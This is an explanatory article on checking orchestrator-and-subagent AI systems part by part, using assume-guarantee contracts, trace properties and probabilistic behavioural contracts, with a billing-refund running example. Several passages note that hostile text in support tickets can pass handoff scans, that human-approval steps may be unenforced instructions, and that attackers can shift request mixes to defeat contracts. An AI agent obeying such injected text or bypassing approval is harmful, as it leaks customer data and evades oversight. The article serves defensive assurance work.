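# Compositional assurance for AI systems in which an orchestrator delegates work to subagents

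## Orchestrators, subagents and the idea of checking a system part by part

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing an action, such as reading a file or sending a message, seeing the result and choosing again. Several AI companies now sell systems in which many agents share one task. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. The others, its subagents, each carry out a part, and in some systems they can delegate pieces of it to subagents of their own. A handoff occurs whenever one agent passes instructions, context, permissions or results to another.

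Compositional assurance means trying to show that a system made up of an orchestrator and its subagents is acceptably safe by checking each agent separately and then combining the results. Engineers have long reasoned this way about circuits and conventional software, whose parts have fixed interfaces. Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary prose and can do many things nobody listed in advance, so it is unclear how far the method applies to them.

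Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegation from task-splitting because whoever delegates also assigns authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome. That authority can be broader than the task, since a subagent with a database password can do whatever the password allows, however narrow its instructions are.

### What crosses a handoff

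Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented example of a system with an orchestrator and subagents. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build applications on Claude Code, a developer defines a subagent by writing a description of when to use it and a system prompt (its standing instructions). The developer can also specify its tools and model. The orchestrator reads the descriptions and decides on its own when to call each subagent.

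The subagent normally starts with an empty conversation. It receives its own system prompt, a single prompt that the orchestrator writes for the occasion, the definitions of its tools and, unless the developer turns this off, the project's file of standing notes. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or system prompt. If a user mentioned an hour ago that a certain customer wants no e-mail, a mail subagent learns of it only if the orchestrator thinks to write it down. (A "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far, is the exception.)

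The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message, which it may summarise further before a user sees it. Claude Code scans the subagent's message for text that imitates the software's own control tags or the start of a new conversational turn, and neutralises any it finds. The scan doesn't remove or reword anything else, so a false or manipulative sentence in plain English gets through.

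A subagent with a tool list gets only those tools, and one without a list gets every tool available to subagents. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, each agent in the company's hosted service has its own conversation history, but all of them share one sandbox, one filesystem and one store of credentials. Common files, repositories, queues and services like these form a shared environment, through which two agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. OpenAI's *Subagents* states that in Codex, the company's coding agent, a new subagent takes on whatever permission choices the user has made during the session, even where the subagent's own file sets different defaults. A developer who tested the subagent under those defaults may therefore have tested it with different permissions from the ones it has in use.

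### How many agents, and who holds the plan

By default, Claude Code lets subagents nest three layers deep and run twenty at a time, with no spending limit unless the developer sets one. Larger jobs use a different design, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* documents. Claude writes a short JavaScript program to do the orchestrating. The program holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, and calls dozens to hundreds of agents in a run. By default, at most 16 agents run at once, and the runtime stops at 1,000 in total. The agents are still language models, but the script has an advantage for assurance because a person can read it before it runs and compare it with earlier versions. An orchestrating model plans turn by turn and offers nothing comparable to inspect.

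Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, lets the model make the plan. In its *Agent Swarm*, one orchestrator directs up to 300 subagents through as many as 4,000 steps, and the subagents report back only their key conclusions. The attraction is speed, which Moonshot puts at about 4.5 times that of a single agent.

Nobody writes the roles in a Kimi swarm beforehand. By default, Anthropic's hosted service also lets an orchestrator invent subagents during a run, although a developer can restrict it to a fixed list. Checking a system part by part requires a list of parts, and in these systems that list may not exist until the run has started.

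Besides reporting to the orchestrator, Claude Code subagents can message one another if they have the tool for it. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* compares ordinary subagents with experimental "agent teams". Workers in these teams routinely message each other directly, and the software does not give them separate copies of the files they edit.

### A running example

Suppose a company's billing software has charged some customers twice. An orchestrator must fix the fault and write to the affected customers. It has four subagents, and the developer has given each component its own requirement.

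| Component | What it can reach | Its own requirement |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Orchestrator | The four subagents and their reports | Give each part of the job to the right subagent and pass results on complete |
| Ticket reader | Support tickets, which anyone outside the company can write | Report accurately what the tickets contain |
| Database agent | Customer records and charges | Return the records a request asks for; change a charge only on request |
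| Coding agent | The billing code and its tests | Repair the fault without breaking a test |
| Mail agent | Outgoing e-mail | Send the text it receives to the address it receives |

The company cares about three things:

1. No customer record leaves the company except to that customer.
2. No charge changes without human approval.
3. The task ends.

These are system properties, requirements on the behaviour of the whole. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) uses a similar set-up as its motivating example, a helpdesk assistant that reads an incoming e-mail, looks up the customer's history, drafts a reply and updates the ticket. Paduraru and colleagues expect trouble from hostile text in the e-mail, failing services, privacy rules and long chains of handoffs.

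The privacy property can fail here even when every row of the table holds. Suppose the orchestrator asks the database agent for the records of all forty customers who paid twice, and the agent returns them. The orchestrator passes the full list to the mail agent with a request to write to each customer. The mail agent then sends the text it received, including the list, to all forty addresses. This is the worst step at which to discover the mistake, because sending can't be undone. Tomašev and colleagues single out sending an external e-mail as an irreversible act that calls for stricter safeguards than drafting one.

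The approval property has a different weakness, which is that the approval step may be only an instruction. In Anthropic's hosted service, a developer can tell the orchestrator to describe its plan and wait for a go-ahead before it launches a large run, but Anthropic notes that nothing enforces this. Claude Code's scripted workflows take no user input mid-run apart from permission prompts, so Anthropic advises developers who want a human to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow. In the billing case, one workflow would prepare the refunds, a person would review them, and a second workflow would carry them out.

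### Traces, properties and contracts

A trace is the ordered record of what a system did in one run: messages, tool calls, reads, writes and results. A fragment from the billing job might run "database agent reads 40 charges; coding agent commits a patch; manager approves 40 refunds". Paduraru and colleagues write a trace as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₁, s₁, …, s_T),

where each a is an action, each o the observation that came back, and each s the state of the whole system at that moment. The state covers shared memory, each agent's context, the orchestrator's counters and budgets, and the condition of outside services. A real log keeps only a filtered part of it, partly to avoid storing sensitive text, and a monitor can judge a property only if the log kept the relevant facts. A log that replaces each letter's contents with a hash cannot by itself reveal whose record the letter contained.

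A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite point in the trace. The approval and privacy rules are both safety properties. A trace violates the approval rule at the first step where a charge changes without an approval that covers the change, and it violates the privacy rule when a letter goes out with the wrong record in it.

A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, as in "the task ends". No finite trace can refute it, because an agent still retrying after a thousand steps might succeed on the next. Engineers therefore often substitute a deadline. "The task ends within 4,000 steps" is a safety property, since any run that reaches step 4,001 violates it. Paduraru and colleagues use such a fixed horizon, and count a safe abort or an explicit report of failure as an ending. That is sensible for the billing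 job, because if the manager never answers, the run should end without changing the charges.

They also propose an earlier warning. A function Φ measures the remaining work, for example

Φ = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries,

and the monitor reports a stuck run if Φ fails to fall at every step of a set window while the run continues. The measure is cheap to compute, though it would also flag a healthy run that keeps polling for a slow manager's approval. They have not yet reported experiments with the framework, so how often such false alarms would occur is unknown.

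A local check is any test, proof or monitor that covers one component alone. For example, a tester could send the mail agent a thousand requests in a test environment and confirm that every letter reaches the address in its request. The mail agent would have passed this check before the leak to forty customers. Requiring it to send each customer only that customer's record would not fix the problem by itself, because the agent cannot see the database or tell whose record a paragraph came from. It can meet this requirement only if an upstream component supplies text that belongs to the addressee.

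A contract makes that dependence explicit by pairing an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behaviour when the assumption holds. The mail agent's contract could be "assuming each request contains one customer's record and that customer's address on file, the agent sends that text to that address and nowhere else." If the assumption is false, the guarantee does not apply, so some other component has to guarantee what the mail agent assumes. Paduraru and colleagues use the word "contract" more loosely, for any condition on a step or a trace that a machine can check. Their version is easier to monitor, but it does not by itself record which component relies on which.

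### The question, and why people want a yes

In a system with components C₁, …, Cₙ, including the orchestrator, each component Cᵢ has its own requirement Rᵢ. The joining conditions specify which components may call which others, with which tools and credentials, which files they share, and what happens when one fails. An assurance method is compositional for a system property P if the joining conditions and the fact that each Cᵢ meets Rᵢ are enough to guarantee that every trace the system can produce satisfies P. The formal rules for combining contracts state conditions under which this guarantee holds. Language models complicate the premise that each component meets its requirement, because they sample their outputs and the evidence usually shows only that a component met its requirement in the cases tested.

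Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, with well-defined inputs and outputs. That is close to the setting contracts need. The paper also reports that agents are much worse at dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals, and it warns that quirks harmless in one agent might compound into unwanted results across many.

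Checking a system part by part is attractive in practice because it takes far fewer checks than testing every combination of behaviours. Suppose each of the five components in the billing job can behave in ten distinguishable ways. Checking them separately takes 50 checks, while checking every combination takes 10⁵, or 100,000. A sixth component would raise these figures to 60 and 1,000,000. Timing adds many more possibilities. If the four subagents each take ten steps in parallel on shared files, those steps can interleave in 40!/(10!)⁴ ways, about 4.7 × 10²¹. Most of these orders will not affect the outcome, but a tester does not know beforehand which ones will. End-to-end tests are still worth running, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

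Reuse is another reason to check a system part by part. In Anthropic's hosted service, a developer can define an agent once and list it under several orchestrators. Each listing points to a fixed version of the agent until the developer updates the reference. Evidence about that version could in principle be reused, so a company that had thoroughly checked its mail agent for billing would not have to repeat all the checks when marketing wanted the same agent. The evidence would cover the new use only if marketing's orchestrator also met the contract's assumption about whose data goes into a letter.

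The underlying models also change often. Moonshot introduced Agent Swarm with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, upgraded it with K2.6 in April and now runs it on K3. Developers can also set the model separately for each subagent, and a model can change without anyone editing the system. If a workflow script asks for a model that is not on an organisation's permitted list, Claude Code runs that agent on a substitute. If only tests of the whole system counted as evidence, the company would have to start testing again after each such change. With contracts, it could recheck the changed component against its own contract and keep the rest of the evidence, as long as the way the components fit together had stayed the same.

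Earlier results about a subagent may no longer apply when the orchestrator changes, even if the subagent stays the same, because the orchestrator writes its instructions. Moonshot AI, for example, trains only the orchestrator of its swarm and leaves the subagents' abilities frozen. After retraining, a subagent may receive requests unlike any in its tests, so somebody has to establish again that its contract's assumption holds.

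## How guarantees about parts combine

Computer scientists worked out the rules for combining contracts in the early 1980s, for programs whose parts run at the same time. The general method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy used a pair of assertions to specify each process in a network where processes communicate only by sending messages. Cliff Jones gave a rule in 1983 for programs whose threads share memory. The billing job involves both situations because its agents exchange messages and work on common files.

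### The basic rule

Let M₁ and M₂ be two components and P the property somebody wants. The rule needs an intermediate statement A, and runs as follows:

1. M₁ guarantees A.
2. M₂ guarantees P whenever A holds.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, give the short proof. When the two components run together, they can produce only traces that both allow. M₁ allows any such trace, so A holds. M₂ allows it too, and A holds, so P holds. The proof requires complete descriptions of the components. If the description of M₁ omits something M₁ can do, such as writing to a file that M₂ reads, the joint system can produce traces that the proof doesn't cover.

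Suppose the database agent hands its results straight to the mail agent. Let A be "every packet for mailing holds one customer's record and that customer's address on file", and let P be "no record leaves by e-mail except to the customer it belongs to". Line 2 holds because, under its contract, the mail agent sends the text only to the given address. Line 1 does not hold, because the developer required the database agent only to return the records a request asks for, and a request for forty customers produces one packet with forty records. If the developer changes the requirement to "return one packet per customer, whatever the request", line 1 holds and P follows.

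In the actual job, the orchestrator carries results from one agent to the other, so the argument needs a third link. Namjoshi and Trefler state the rule for a chain of any length, in which each component assumes what the one before it guarantees. The orchestrator would have to guarantee that every mail request is one packet, copied unchanged. Merging packets to reduce the number of calls would break that guarantee, and a tester can check for merging without running the mail agent. P covers only e-mail, so the company's full privacy rule needs a similar argument for every other way information can leave the system.

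The intermediate statement can be much simpler than a full description of the other component. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of 233344 and 233577899. One process holds a and subtracts b from it whenever a is larger. The other holds b and subtracts a from it whenever b is larger. Both numbers end up equal to the greatest common divisor. If the first process is rewritten to copy b and then compare and subtract using the copy, it is no longer correct on its own, because b might change after the copying. It is correct if b stays fixed while a is larger than b, and the other process satisfies that assumption. The proof for the first process uses nothing else about the second. The same applies to a database agent that reads a charge, works out the refund and then writes the new figure. A proof that the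 agent works correctly has to assume that nobody else changes that charge in the meantime, but it doesn't need to assume anything about what the other agents are for.

### When each part relies on the other

Agents that work back and forth often depend on each other, and then no chain has a first link. Suppose the database agent keeps a list of double charges still outstanding, and the orchestrator requests refunds from that list. Their contracts could be:

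- **Orchestrator:** assuming the list has been right so far, every refund request concerns a charge that is still outstanding.
- **Database agent:** assuming every request so far concerned an outstanding charge, the list is right. (A second refund for the same charge would throw its balances out.)

Ordinary logic doesn't let us conclude that the list is always right and the requests are always proper. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) gives a simple counterexample. In it, two components may do anything, and each has the same statement L as both its assumption and its guarantee. Each component guarantees L whenever L holds, which is trivially true, so nothing follows about whether L holds.

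The way out is to take account of time. Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to last at least one step longer than its assumption. If a component's surroundings have behaved through step n, the component must behave through step n + 1. The conclusion then follows by induction:

- At the start, nobody has made a request and the list is right, so both guarantees hold.
- Suppose both have held through step n. The list has been right through step n, so the orchestrator's requests are proper through step n + 1. The requests have been proper through step n, so the list is right through step n + 1.
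- Both guarantees therefore hold at every step.

Any first violation would have to come from an agent whose own assumption still held, which the agent's contract forbids. Without the extra step, both agents could fail at the same moment, each excused by the other's failure. An agent that reacts only to messages it has already received naturally fits this pattern.

The guarantee is weaker if it only has to hold when the assumption holds over the whole run. It would then allow an improper request on Monday if the list went wrong on Tuesday. Abadi and Lamport, who used this weaker form in earlier work, point out that a component would have to foresee the future to exploit the difference, so the stricter form rules out no real component. Misra and Chandy's rule already included the extra step, and Abadi and Lamport say it is the first rule they know of that handles such circular reasoning.

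Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem extends the argument to any number of components. Give component i the assumption Eᵢ and the guarantee Mᵢ, and let the whole system have the assumption E and the guarantee M. When all of these are safety properties, the main conditions are:

1. E and M₁, …, Mₙ together imply every Eᵢ.
2. E and M₁, …, Mₙ together imply M.

Both conditions can be checked from the contracts alone, without looking inside any component. One of the additional technical conditions matters for agents that share files. Abadi and Lamport join two queues of N places each end to end and prove that the result behaves as a single queue of 2N + 1 places. When their descriptions let only one component act at a time, the proof requires that no two components change their outputs in the same step. Two coding agents that save the same file at once violate a condition of this kind.

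The induction fails for liveness properties. Suppose the coding agent will not commit its patch until the charges are correct, because its tests compare against them, and the database agent will not correct the charges until the patch is committed, because the fault might recur. The coding agent's contract is "assuming the charges are eventually corrected, the patch is eventually committed", and the database agent's contract is the reverse. Both agents meet their contracts while waiting forever for each other. Neither breaks its guarantee at any particular step, since it could still act at the next one, so there is no first violation for the induction to rule out. Abadi and Lamport give a simpler example, in which two processes repeatedly copy each other's variable and both variables start at 0. Each process can guarantee that its variable is always 0 if the other's is, and both variables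 do stay at 0. Each can also guarantee that its variable eventually becomes 1 if the other's does, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

The simplest repair is to make one of the guarantees unconditional. If the database agent corrects the charges without waiting, perhaps with billing switched off, the basic rule applies and the patch follows.

A deadline also helps, because it lets the developer find the deadlock without assembling the system. Suppose both agents must finish by step 200. At step 199 neither deadline has passed, so neither assumption has failed, and under the one-step rule each agent must finish by step 200 whether or not the other has. An agent that only waits cannot do this, so it fails its own local check.

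Logicians have also found rules that allow liveness assumptions directly, among them Tsay, but those rules need more elaborate conditions.

### Calculating with contracts

Later researchers defined contracts so that engineers can combine and compare them by calculation. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) describe components by their behaviours, so that one component can have separate contracts for function, timing and other aspects. *Contracts for system design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues, 2018) presents the theory at book length.

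A contract here is a pair C = (A, G) of sets of traces. An environment is acceptable if all its traces lie in A. A component implements the contract if each of its traces that lies in A also lies in G. The contract does not restrict the component's traces outside A, so adding all traces outside A to G does not change which components implement the contract. A contract with those traces added is in saturated form, which *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) calls canonical form. A component implements a saturated contract exactly when all its traces lie in G.

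For two saturated contracts, the combined contract is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined contract guarantees everything that the two components guarantee. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains that one component may guarantee part of what the other assumes, and the outside world should not have to guarantee it again. A trace therefore meets the combined assumption if it satisfies both components' assumptions or violates at least one of their guarantees. The result is the strongest contract that holds for every system whose components meet their own contracts, according to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026). *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) provides a computer-checked version of the theory.

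The billing job gives an example small enough to work out completely. Let the database agent pass packets directly to the mail agent again, and classify each trace by three facts about a single letter:

- r: the orchestrator's request names one customer.
- s: the packet holds one customer's record and that customer's address.
- l: the letter discloses no record to anyone but its owner.

The database agent assumes r and guarantees s, so its saturated guarantee G₁ is "s or not r". The mail agent assumes s and guarantees l, so its saturated guarantee G₂ is "l or not s". Each of r, s and l can be true or false of a trace, so there are eight kinds of trace.

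| Row | r | s | l | A₁ | G₁ | A₂ | G₂ | Combined G | Combined A |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | in | in | in | in | in | in |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | in | in | in | out | out | in |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | in | out | out | in | out | in |
| 4 | yes | no | no | in | out | out | in | out | in |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | out | in | in | in | in | out |
| 6 | no | yes | no | out | in | in | out | out | in |
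| 7 | no | no | yes | out | in | out | in | in | out |
| 8 | no | no | no | out | in | out | in | in | out |

Every trace in which r is true lies in the combined assumption, so the orchestrator can satisfy that assumption by naming one customer per request, whatever the two agents do next. The combined assumption doesn't require the mail agent's assumption s, because the database agent ensures it. If the developer had used A₁ ∩ A₂ instead, the assumption would contain only rows 1 and 2, and the orchestrator would be responsible for the contents of a packet it never handles. The letter is safe in row 1, which is the only row in both the combined assumption and the combined guarantee.

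The leak to forty customers is row 8. It satisfies the combined guarantee but violates the combined assumption, so both agents met their contracts and the orchestrator broke the condition they depended on.

Refinement means replacing a contract with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less. For saturated contracts, C′ refines C if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. Suppose the company wants the pair of agents to meet the contract "assuming r, l". Its assumption is rows 1 to 4, and its saturated guarantee, "l or not r", is every row except 2 and 4. The combined assumption contains rows 1 to 4, and the combined guarantee (rows 1, 5, 7 and 8) contains neither row 2 nor row 4. The combined contract therefore refines the one the company wants.

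If C₁′ refines C₁, then C₁′ combined with C₂ refines C₁ combined with C₂. Shrinking G₁ can only shrink G₁ ∩ G₂, and it can only enlarge the part of the combined assumption that lies outside G₁ ∩ G₂. A developer could therefore, in principle, replace the model behind one subagent and leave the others alone. A new database agent that produces single-customer packets for any request assumes less than the old one and guarantees more, so it can replace the old one. If the new agent also needs an account number in each request, it assumes more, and the developer would have to recheck the orchestrator.

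Two contracts are compatible if there is an environment in which both components can do their work. Suppose the mail agent assumes that each packet contains the last digits of the customer's card, while the database agent guarantees never to release card details. Then no trace satisfies both assumptions and both guarantees. The formulas still return a combined contract, but its assumption contains only traces in which one of the agents violates its guarantee. Each agent could still pass its local check, so a developer has to test for compatibility separately.

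Software can do these calculations for larger contracts. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that works with constraints on variables, because sets of traces are awkward to represent in a program. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) builds on *Pacti*'s algebra and gives formulas for unsaturated contracts. Its combined assumption is (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂), which agrees with the formula above when G₁ and G₂ are saturated.

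All of this assumes that a contract is either kept or broken on a given trace. Agents that fail some percentage of the time need probabilistic contracts. Some security requirements cannot be expressed as contracts of this kind because they compare several possible traces.

### Finding the assumption

To use these rules, the prover still has to find a suitable intermediate statement, and the property to be proved is often not enough. Namjoshi and Trefler give an example with two processes that juggle four tokens. Each process has a left and a right hand, and every hand starts full. At each step, each left hand takes its next state from the other process's right hand, and each right hand takes its next state from the left hand of the same process. Both left hands therefore stay full forever. But the prover cannot show this with a circular rule that uses only the statements "my left hand is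 full" and "your left hand is full", because the next state of a left hand depends on a right hand, which neither statement mentions. The proof succeeds once the prover adds the right hands to the statements.

*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) automated the search for assumptions using a model checker, a program that explores every state a finite system can reach. For example, a component called Input might accept an item and send it on, while a component called Output delivers it and returns an acknowledgement. Acceptances and deliveries should alternate. Input fails this requirement when checked alone, because nothing stops a delivery from happening before any item has arrived. The learning algorithm proposes an assumption about the rest of the system and corrects it using counterexamples like this one. Here it can arrive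 at "a delivery happens only after a send". The model checker then confirms that Output satisfies this assumption. If Output violated it, the algorithm would have to determine whether the system had a real fault or the assumption was too strict and needed revising.

Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) later started from assumptions about only a few of the actions at the interface and added others as needed. In several of their case studies, this scaled much better than checking the whole system. The method needs a finite model of each component, though. A workflow script could have one, but a language model that takes free text as input doesn't come with a small list of states to explore.

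A circular rule needs a side condition to exclude empty circles like the one with L. Maier proved that no such condition can be checked on each component separately without sometimes blocking a true conclusion, a limit that better search cannot remove. The argument uses an infinite set of components, each of which allows the same good traces plus one bad trace of its own. Any two different components are safe together because neither allows the other's bad trace, but two copies of the same component are unsafe. If each component is checked separately with a fixed, finite set of yes-or-no questions, there are only finitely many combinations of answers, so two different components must have identical answers. The side condition then has to treat that safe pair the same way as a pair of copies, so it either rejects the safe pair or accepts the unsafe one.

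A sound rule still never proves anything false. But if the rule does not apply, the system may still be safe, and someone has to examine the components together to find out. Namjoshi and Trefler have a circular rule that is complete in a different sense, because it lets the prover add further statements, as with the jugglers' right hands. They also show how to convert proofs between this rule and the basic one. Maier comments that such rules trade a simpler system for a harder search.

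### Whether it saves any work

Lamport proved the Composition Theorem with Abadi but later came to doubt that it was of much use. *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (Lamport, 1998) argues that splitting a proof by component rearranges its steps and adds work, because the prover must also invent the assumptions and check the theorem's conditions. At best, the remaining steps are those a direct proof would have needed. Lamport estimates that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the system's detailed description. On that estimate, a proof for a 1,900-line cache protocol is about 1,500 times as long as one for a 50-line algorithm, and splitting the protocol into components doesn't change this relation.

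Lamport allows two exceptions. Decomposition is worthwhile when the parts become small enough for a model checker, because the computer then does the extra work. It is also unavoidable for a component that may be used in several different systems, but he thought it naive to expect engineers to make that effort, and in 1997 doubted that it would become a practical concern within 15 years.

Agent systems now commonly reuse components, which is one reason to work component by component. Another is that the components may have different owners. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) presents contracts as a technical complement to the legal agreements between a manufacturer and its suppliers, who have to develop their parts independently. A company that buys a mail agent from a vendor usually cannot see enough of it to write the direct proof that Lamport prefers. Lamport's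 objection is strongest where one team builds and controls the whole system and does not expect to change it.

*Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) studies contracts for agents whose requirements cannot always all be met. In its main example, two trucks and a camera vehicle serve a building site. Their shared task is that the camera vehicle and at least one truck must reach the site within two steps of each call. Each truck should also avoid bad weather and regularly spend two steps in a row at its base. The shared task counts for half of the total score, and each vehicle's own requirements count for a sixth.

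If calls and storms never stop, the best possible score is 5/6. Both trucks can travel in bad weather and get half marks for their own requirements, which gives 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/2. Or one truck can answer every call and get nothing for its own requirements while the other gets full marks, which gives 0 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2. Either arrangement scores 5/6, but the trucks must agree on one. For each total score, the contract therefore lists the permitted ways of dividing it and the assumptions and guarantees that apply. An agent's assumption may restrict only what other agents do, so no agent can escape its duties by breaking its own assumption.

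Dewes and Dimitrova prove that a system whose agents all satisfy such a contract achieves the best score its circumstances allow. They also prove that every system with the best score satisfies some contract of this kind. However, the contract in the second proof writes out each agent's exact behaviour, so the proof does not show that a contract short enough to be useful exists.

They compared three kinds of check on six small systems, using a laptop and a limit of 30 minutes. The times are in seconds.

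| System | Agents | Check by contract | Recheck after changing one agent | Check of the whole system |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 | 24 | over 1,800 |
| Collaborative tasks | 4 | 50 | 4 | 34 |
| Collaborative tasks, scaled up | 6 | 156 | 13 | 289 |
| Helper robots | 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Helper robots | 5 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 | 10 | over 1,800 |

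Checking the whole system directly was faster in three of the six cases, as Lamport would expect. Checking with contracts was faster in the other three, and in two of those the direct check did not finish. The clearest gain came after a change to one agent, when rechecking took between a fifth and about a fortieth of the time of the full contract check and was always faster than the direct check. These agents are finite machines with a few yes-or-no signals, so the results support the method for components that can be modeled exactly but provide little evidence about language models.

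Scores also complicate refinement. With ordinary contracts, relaxing a requirement is harmless, because a system that met the strict version also meets the loose one. But suppose the first truck is no longer penalized for driving in bad weather. A contract that sends the second truck out in storms is now wasteful, since the first could go without penalty. Every agent still satisfies the old contract, but the system no longer achieves the best available score, so the designers have to write a new contract even though they only made one agent's job easier.

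## Writing a contract for a language-model subagent

The rules for combining contracts require someone to state which traces a component may produce, and nobody can do this for the mail agent in the billing job. Its instructions are a paragraph of English, and "write only to the customer concerned" doesn't specify whether a joint account holder counts. The model samples its output, so the same request can produce a correct letter one time and a wrong one the next. No tester can list every possible request, because the orchestrator can send the agent any text, including sentences that a stranger typed into a support ticket.

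A written contract gives the developer a fixed standard. Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that most changes in an agent's behaviour begin outside the team that owns it, for example when a provider retires a model version or a policy owner revises a rule. If the prompt is the only record of what the agent should do, the team has nothing to test the changed agent against. Editing the prompt is a poor remedy because a fix for one case routinely breaks another. Song therefore keeps the contract in a separate, versioned document that the tests refer to.

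### The format

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts Design by Contract, a method in which programmers attach checkable conditions to each piece of code. So far the mail agent has only forwarded text, a job that ordinary code could do. Suppose the company now lets it write a covering note around the customer's record. In Bhardwaj's format, its contract could look like this:

| Part | What it covers | Clauses for the mail agent |
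| :- | :- | :- |
| Preconditions | The state before the agent starts | The request contains one customer's record and that customer's address on file |
| Hard invariants | Every state, without exception | No draft contains information about another customer. The note contains nothing false about the charge, the refund or the fault |
| Hard governance rules | Every action, without exception | Each letter goes only to the address in the request. The record goes out exactly as received. The agent sends one letter per request, and none while a soft clause is failing |
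| Soft invariants | States, with brief failures allowed | The note is courteous. It has at most 120 words |
| Soft governance rules | Actions, with brief failures allowed | Writing a draft uses at most 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) |
| Recovery | What happens when a soft clause fails | The agent rewrites the draft. After two failed rewrites, a person takes over |

The preconditions serve as the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract, but they apply only at the start of a session. If the orchestrator starts one mail agent and sends it forty requests in turn, only the first request has to satisfy the preconditions, and the later ones may contain anything. The company can avoid this problem by starting a new session for each letter.

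### (p, δ, k)-satisfaction

Because the agent is random, Bhardwaj asks only that it keep the contract with a certain probability. Let C_hard(t) be the fraction of hard clauses that hold at step t, and C_soft(t) the fraction of soft ones. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

1. With probability at least p, C_hard(t) = 1 at every step from 0 to T.
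2. With probability at least p, every step t with C_soft(t) < 1 − δ has a step t′ between t and t + k, still within the session, with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ.

The company might choose p = 0.99, δ = 0 and k = 2. At least 99% of sessions must then have no hard violations, and in at least 99% of sessions the agent must repair any soft violation within two steps.

The tolerance δ needs care because it applies to the soft clauses as a group. The mail agent has three, so one failure lowers C_soft to 2/3. With δ = 0.4, the agent could be rude in every letter and still satisfy the contract. The recovery window k also leaves a gap, because an agent that sends a rude letter at step 5 and writes a polite draft at step 6 counts as having recovered in time. The example therefore forbids sending while a soft clause is failing.

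An agent that is very likely to comply at each step can still be likely to violate its contract during a long session. In Bhardwaj's illustration, an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 gets through 100 steps without a violation only 36.6% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the probability of having no unrepaired violations is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. Both figures assume that steps fail independently, and the second applies only to soft clauses. A hard guarantee of 0.99 over 100 steps requires a compliance probability of about 0.9999 at each step.

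The value of p also depends on which requests arrive. Suppose the mail agent avoids hard violations in 99.5% of sessions with ordinary requests, but in only 60% of sessions where the record contains hostile text. If 1% of sessions contain hostile text, p is 0.991 and the agent meets its contract. If 10% do, p is 0.956 and the same agent fails. Classical contract guarantees hold in every environment that satisfies the assumption, but this one holds for a particular mix of requests, which an attacker can change.

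Testing for p takes many sessions. Bhardwaj calculates that estimating it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 18,445. A sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough, needs about 150 to 300, but it answers an easier question, whether p is at most 0.90 or at least 0.95. For the mail agent, 299 sessions in a row without a hard violation would rule out a p below 0.99 at 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a year at exactly p = 0.99 should still expect about 100 with a hard violation. (The framework also has a theorem for combining these probabilities along a chain of agents, which assumes that the agents fail independently.)

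### The first evaluation

Bhardwaj first ran the enforcement software on a benchmark of 200 scenarios, and it found every violation. The test involved no language model. Each scenario is a synthetic trace of five to eight steps that already carries labels, such as whether a message contains personal data, so the perfect score shows only that the software applies its rules correctly to the labels. The benchmark does not test the harder problem of labelling real messages correctly, as Bhardwaj acknowledges.

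The live tests consisted of 1,980 sessions with seven models, all using one contract for a financial adviser. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged 12 clauses after every turn. The main experiment had 420 sessions of six turns each. Half of the agents had the contract's rules in their prompt and got one chance to redo any reply that broke a soft clause. The other half had only the task background.

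| Model | Hard compliance, no contract | Hard compliance, contract | Soft violations per session, no contract | Soft violations per session, contract |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 6.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.914 | 0.946 | 0.30 | 6.50 |
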